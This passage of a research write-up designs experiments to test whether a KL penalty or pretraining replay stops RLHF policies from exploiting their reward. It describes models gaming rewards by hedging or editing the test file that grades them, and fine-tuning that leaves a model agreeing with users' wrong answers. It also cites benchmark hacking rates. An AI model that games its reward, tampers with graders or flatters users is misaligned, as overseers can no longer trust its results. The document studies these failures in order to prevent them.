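In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour also starts to behave badly elsewhere. They wanted the model to learn to give the bad medical advice but still behave well on other questions, to test whether they could confine a behaviour to one area. As anchoring data, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

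Simply mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour but made the model worse at the medical task. A KL penalty gave a better trade-off by keeping the model's predictions on the same examples close to the original model's. Only DPO, which trains on pairs of good and bad answers, did comparably well. The researchers add that independent work on the same medical data also found the KL penalty more effective than mixing.

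A reader was surprised by the gap between mixing in example answers and using a KL penalty, since the two methods should be similar if the answers come from the model itself. One of the researchers replied that the answers didn't come from the model. Mixing therefore taught the model the dataset's particular patterns, while the KL penalty required it to stay consistent with its original behaviour. Some of the "good" answers were also good only compared with a worse alternative. The researcher agreed that repeating the test with answers from the original model would be valuable.

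This explanation fits the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues, in which the two methods also used the same text and differed only in the target. A poor replay result can therefore reflect a mismatch between the data and the model rather than a limit of retention.

The KL penalty here applies to fixed examples, not to responses that the policy generates during reinforcement learning, so this result is not evidence that the RLHF penalty suppresses exploits. Azarbal and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as a kind of catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses its earlier good behaviour. On that view, the penalty worked by helping the model retain that behaviour.

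### Protection that depends on the choice of data

In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with wrong answers, including on questions about capital cities and medicine. It did this even when it could give the correct answer if asked directly.

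This is closer to our bridge example than emergent misalignment is, because the model behaves badly while keeping the skill it needs to behave well. The anchoring data consisted of conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. The KL penalty again looked promising, and the best result came from removing the part of each training update that conflicted with the anchoring data. But the results varied widely across six training seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

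The anchoring data had to include corrections about greatest common divisors to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. Corrections on more distant subjects didn't work.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in an artificial task, in which a Gemma model learned to choose a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word. When they then trained it to reverse its choices for words about positive emotions, it learned the new rule but lost all accuracy on every other category of word. Adding examples with one word from another category usually fixed the answers for that word but little else. With five words, accuracy began to recover in other categories too, although words for negative emotions remained difficult to protect.

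These were supervised experiments with small models and little anchoring data, and ordinary pretraining replay covers far more subjects. But they suggest that replay could preserve reading comprehension without preserving the habit of answering plainly, if few of the replayed documents contain plain answers. If the policy then kept hedging, we couldn't tell whether it had forgotten how to answer plainly.

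## Confounds and the additional arms that address them

The four-arm experiment can overestimate or underestimate how much the KL penalty suppresses reward exploits, for reasons unrelated to the exploits themselves. For example, replay changes how the optimizer behaves and brings back old habits along with old skills, and the penalty slows training. Some of these problems need only extra measurements on policies already trained, while others need extra arms.

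### Replay changes how the optimizer behaves

Adam, InstructGPT's optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the combined gradients, so a large replay gradient shrinks the reward's part of each step. Suppose the replay gradient for some weight is typically three times as large as the reward gradient and unrelated to it. The combined gradient is then typically √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as large as the reward gradient alone, so the reward moves that weight only about a third as far per step as it would without replay.

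This could explain why, among InstructGPT's runs, only those without replay consistently diverged at learning rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the ratio of three were right, replay would raise that threshold to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly the top of the range that Ouyang and colleagues tried.

Replay may also stabilize training. Marek and colleagues found that it let small models train at high learning rates without the forgetting that such rates usually cause. Kotha and Liang saw the loss jump in the first steps of fine-tuning and suggest that replay reduces the jump because the training data then differs less from the earlier data.

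The resulting bias can be in either direction. If replay slows reward learning, the replay policy has had less time to find exploits, and its lower gaming rate will look like a benefit of preserved skills. But if the learning rate is high enough to destabilize only the runs without replay, those policies may write nonsense that earns little reward. They would then show little gaming, which would make replay seem to increase it.

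To separate these effects from retention, the experimenter can add an arm with the same number of extra updates on text that teaches the policy nothing. Random or shuffled text won't do, because the policy would learn to predict it and forget ordinary language. A better choice is text that the current policy has just written without a prompt. The average next-token gradient on such text is zero:

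E[ ∇ log π(d) ] = Σ π(d) ∇ log π(d) = Σ ∇ π(d) = ∇ 1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1. The gradient on any one text isn't zero, so these updates add noise and enlarge Adam's divisor, but they don't move the policy in any consistent direction. The text has to come from the current policy, because text from the frozen starting model would be real replay.

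The experimenter should scale this loss until its gradient is as large as the one in the replay arm. If gaming then falls as much as it does with real replay, the optimizer is probably responsible. The noise could also make the weights drift and cause some forgetting, so this arm needs the skill tests too.

An easier but partial remedy is to give the two losses separate Adam optimizers, so that the size of the replay gradient no longer affects the reward's step. In very small models, experimenters can also use plain gradient descent, which doesn't adaptively rescale gradients. Policies trained this way can still learn to game the reward, as Li and colleagues' tiny transformer did.

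### Replay restores habits as well as skills

InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, show how much of PPO's gain replay can undo. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic grader judged true when the prompt contained six example questions and answers. The last column gives the drop from PPO to PPO-ptx as a share of PPO's gain over GPT-3.

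| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 | 106% |
| 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 30% |
| 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 9% |

Replay removed the whole improvement in truthfulness in the smallest model but very little of it in the largest. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic graders overstated PPO's gains. But human ratings match the result for the smallest model, which was the only one of their reinforcement-learning models to do slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

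GPT-3's other behaviors returned in PPO-ptx mainly when the prompt contained no instruction. On a test in which models complete sentences that might lead to toxic text, PPO-ptx at every size was about as toxic as GPT-3 without an instruction and less toxic when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion. Results were similar on the CrowS-Pairs bias test, where the largest PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3 without an instruction but scored 0.243 with one, closer to PPO's 0.270 than to GPT-3's 0.362.

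This is fairly good news for replay as a control, because most RLHF prompts are instructions. But the smallest model lost its gains on TruthfulQA even with an instruction prompt, so the experimenter can't rely on this.

The same test gives a rough idea of how replay might affect hedging. One prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, so declining to answer wasn't an exploit. The largest PPO model gave true but uninformative answers about 50% of the time, compared with 32% for PPO-ptx and 34% for GPT-3. At 6 billion parameters the figures were 74%, 38% and 20%. So replay seems to have moved the policy back towards GPT-3's willingness to commit to an answer. But when the prompt also included the six examples, the difference between PPO and PPO-ptx shrank to 6 points for the largest models and reversed at 6 billion parameters.

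If replay makes a policy more willing to commit to an answer, it could reduce hedging without preserving any skill, and we would overestimate how much retention helps. If the replayed text contains many examples of an exploit, replay could keep gaming high for a reason unrelated to the reward, and we would wrongly conclude that retention doesn't help. Replay can also restore misconceptions, which lower the true reward. An experimenter who measures gaming as the gap between proxy and true reward would then record more gaming even if the policy used no more exploits.

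The experimenter could address this by building two sets of pretraining documents for replay, one with very little hedging and one with a lot, and training a replay arm on each. If both arms retain the same skills but hedge at different rates, the replayed text is affecting the exploit. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic text out of the replay data and cite a method by Ngo and colleagues that would also suit hedging. That method removes documents after which a language model is likely to produce certain trigger phrases, which here could include "sources may differ". Filtering may also remove careful scientific prose, so each version of the replay data has to pass the skill check again.

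If the experimenter can fix the flaw in the reward, a replay run with the fixed reward is also useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in language-model evaluation, recommends reporting whether reward hacking persists once the loophole is closed. If a replay policy still hedges when hedging earns no extra reward, the hedging probably came from the starting model or the replayed text.

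### Retained skill can help a policy find exploits

A policy needs programming skill to edit the test file that grades its work. If replay preserves that skill, the policy may game the reward more. It may also solve more problems honestly, and the two effects could cancel out and leave the gaming rate unchanged.

Replay might even help a policy learn a new exploit, just as it helped the models that Kotha and Liang fine-tuned learn new subjects. Their gains were equivalent to having 1.87 times as many examples for instruction following, 1.49 times as many for mathematics and 1.09 times as many for code. In their web navigation test, the replayed text was instruction-following chat, which is closer to demonstrations than to pretraining documents.

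The benefit of replay disappeared when the models had already seen three quarters of the new data in the first stage of training. Replay would therefore help most with exploits that have little precedent in pretraining, such as a trick that fools one particular grader. It should have little effect on hedging, which is common in ordinary text.

The mechanism may not carry over to reinforcement learning, however. Kotha and Liang think that ordinary fine-tuning overfits a small, fixed set of examples, and they show in a simple regression model that mixing in old data reduces this overfitting. A policy in RLHF writes new responses throughout training, so it has less opportunity to overfit this way.

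It isn't clear that more skilful models game rewards more in general:

- In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long tasks, stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden ones.
- In *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding test, hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at higher rates on ambiguous problems. Stronger models may also hack just as much, only on harder tasks than the ones in the test.
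- Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance.

These comparisons provide little evidence about replay because the models differ in more than skill. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any effect of scale from such rates, since training, prompts and task mix also vary. The four arms are easier to compare because they all start from the same model.

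To address this confound, the experimenter can measure a policy's ability to exploit the reward separately from how often it does so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) does something similar in a coding environment, directly probing each model's understanding of its grader. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest probe score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked 48% of the time, less often than the other instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that safety training partly suppressed the model's hacking. A small Qwen model scored 0.10 on the probe and hacked 8% of the time, so it may have been unable to hack more often.

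In our experiment, the probe could describe the grader to each policy and ask for a response that scores highly without being right. Suppose the policy trained with neither term can produce such a response on 50% of prompts, the replay policy can on 80%, and both game the reward on 40%. The policy trained with neither term then games the reward on four fifths of the prompts where it can, while the replay policy does so on only half. In this case replay preserved the ability to cheat but made the policy less likely to use it.

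The probe would also help explain a low gaming rate under the KL penalty. If the penalized policy can't produce the exploit when asked, the penalty probably kept it from discovering the exploit during training. If it can, the penalty is keeping it from using an exploit it is capable of. The probe is unnecessary for hedging because every arm's policy can write caveats.

If replay helps the policy learn exploits, comparing gaming in the KL-only and replay-only arms will overstate how much the KL penalty suppresses exploits. Comparing the KL-only arm with the arm that has neither term avoids this.

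### The skill tests may miss the skill that matters

A policy trained with replay could pass every skill test and still have lost an untested skill that it needs to earn reward without exploits. It would then keep exploiting the reward because of that loss, and we would wrongly count this as evidence against the retention explanation.

Whether an experiment detects forgetting can depend on which tests it uses. With few-shot prompts, InstructGPT's largest PPO model matched GPT-3's 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and improved from 61.4% to 71.1% on judging whether a passage supports a conclusion. An experimenter who used only these two tests would have found no forgetting. But the model's score on QuAC, which asks a series of questions about one passage, fell from 45.4 to 36.0, and replay raised it to 47.0.

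The best tests therefore measure the component skills of the RLHF task. To answer the bridge question honestly, a policy has to find the date in the passage, recognize that the passage answers the question, and write a short, direct answer. With passages from the RLHF prompts, the experimenter can test the first skill by asking the policy to choose among several dates, and the second by asking whether the passage contains the answer. The experimenter can test the third by asking for only the year.

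The skill that matters in long programming tasks may be broader than writing correct code. *SpecBench* attributes the stronger models' advantage to working out what a specification intends, whereas weaker models wrote brittle code for individual features. Short programming exercises could easily miss the loss of this skill.

The experimenter can also compare gaming more directly by keeping only the prompts on which the policies from all the arms pass the component tests. For example, if the policy trained with neither term hedges on 40% of all prompts and on 38% of the prompts where it demonstrably has the skills it needs, then losing those skills can't explain most of its hedging.

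The remaining prompts will tend to be easy. If exploits are more common on hard tasks, as *EvilGenie* suggests they might be, the result may not hold for the removed prompts. The check is still useful because it needs no extra training and doesn't rely on an average skill score.

### The KL penalty may only slow training

If the KL penalty does no more than early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, slow learning will look like suppression in a comparison at equal steps. To check for this, the experimenter can add versions of the two no-penalty arms that stop when their proxy reward matches that of the finished KL-only policy. The proxy reward should exclude the KL penalty so that all the policies are scored on the same scale.

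Matching on proxy reward can still make the penalty look better than it is, because Gao and colleagues' penalized policies had a higher proxy score than unpenalized ones at any given distance but no higher gold score. Suppose, for example, that the gold score at distance d is d(1 − 0.5 log d), where d is again the square root of the KL distance, and that the proxy score is d without a penalty and 1.2d with one. These numbers are invented, but the gold score has the shape that Gao and colleagues found.

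| Comparison | Gold score, no penalty | Gold score, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At a proxy score of 2.4 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| At a proxy score of 6 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| At each policy's best checkpoint | 1.36 | 1.36 |

The penalty never achieves anything that early stopping couldn't, though it seems to help a lot at a proxy score of 6 because the penalized policy reached that score without moving as far past the peak. The experimenter should therefore also compare the checkpoints with the highest true reward from each arm, choosing them on one set of prompts and scoring them on another, since the highest of many noisy scores will usually be too high.

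The early-stopped replay policy also shows whether replay and early stopping together could replace the penalty. At the same true reward as the policy trained with both terms, it would have to keep its skills and game the reward no more than that policy does.

### The two terms use different text and different anchors

Even if the KL penalty reduces gaming and replay doesn't, we won't know whether the text, the anchor or the direction of the KL divergence is responsible. Two intermediate arms let us change these one at a time.

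| Arm | Text | What it holds the policy to | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining replay | Pretraining documents | The documents' own next tokens | Forward |
| KL penalty on pretraining text | Pretraining documents | The reference model's predictions | Forward |
| Replay of reference responses | The reference model's responses to RLHF prompts | The reference model's predictions | Forward |
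| Ordinary KL penalty | The policy's responses to RLHF prompts | The reference model's predictions | Reverse |

Applying the KL penalty to pretraining text isolates the effect of anchoring the policy to the reference model. This arm uses the same documents as replay but trains the policy to keep predicting them as the reference model did, instead of learning to predict them better. It should also be the safer choice for retention when the experimenter has only substitute pretraining data, as in the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues. If the policy keeps its skills and still games the reward as much, we can be more confident that retention on ordinary text isn't enough to prevent exploits.

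Replaying the reference model's responses isolates the effect of the prompts. If gaming fell in this arm but not in the one above, that would mean the constraint has to apply to the kind of text where the exploit occurs. Training on these responses, like training on demonstrations, directly makes exploits less likely, so this arm can't serve as a control for retention. It does protect the assistant behaviour learned in fine-tuning, which replaying pretraining documents may not do.

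If gaming falls only under the ordinary penalty, the reverse direction of the KL is probably responsible. The theory predicts this for exploits that the reference model almost never uses, because that model's responses will rarely contain a case that discourages them.

The coefficients in these arms aren't on a common scale, so the experimenter has to sweep each one. Training on the reference model's full set of next-token probabilities in both intermediate arms also helps keep the updates from being noisier in one than in the other.

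Both the choice of reference model and the strength of the KL penalty matter. To check whether reference resets help only by weakening the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference model and lowered β by a matching amount in each round of training. This worked better than a fixed penalty, but not as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues think resets do better because the new reference model keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

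By contrast, switching InstructGPT's reference model between pretrained GPT-3 and the fine-tuned starting policy made little difference to its benchmark scores. The choice of reference model may therefore affect reward exploitation more than skill retention, but the two studies used different models and tasks. All arms of our experiment should use the same reference model, except those that test its effect.

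### Which additions to run first

Three of the additions need no new training, so they are worth including in any version of the experiment. Early stopping comes first because it tests the simplest alternative to suppression. Each further arm needs as many seeds as each of the original four arms, so with ten seeds per arm it adds at least ten runs.

| Priority | Addition | What it resolves | Cost |
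|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early-stopped checkpoints | Whether the KL penalty does more than slow training | Storage and extra scoring |
| 2 | Tests of the task's component skills | Whether replay kept the skills needed for honest success | New test questions |
| 3 | Probe of exploit ability | Whether a policy can't use an exploit or doesn't | New prompts; unnecessary for hedging |
| 4 | Extra updates on the current policy's own text | Whether replay affects gaming through the optimizer | One arm, plus constant text generation |
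| 5 | Replay of reference responses | Whether the constraint must apply to RLHF prompts | One arm; the responses can be generated once |
| 6 | KL penalty on pretraining text | Whether replay's anchor explains its effect | One arm, plus running the reference model on every document |
| 7 | Replay with different or filtered text | Whether replay changes habits directly | At least two arms, a filter and repeated skill checks |
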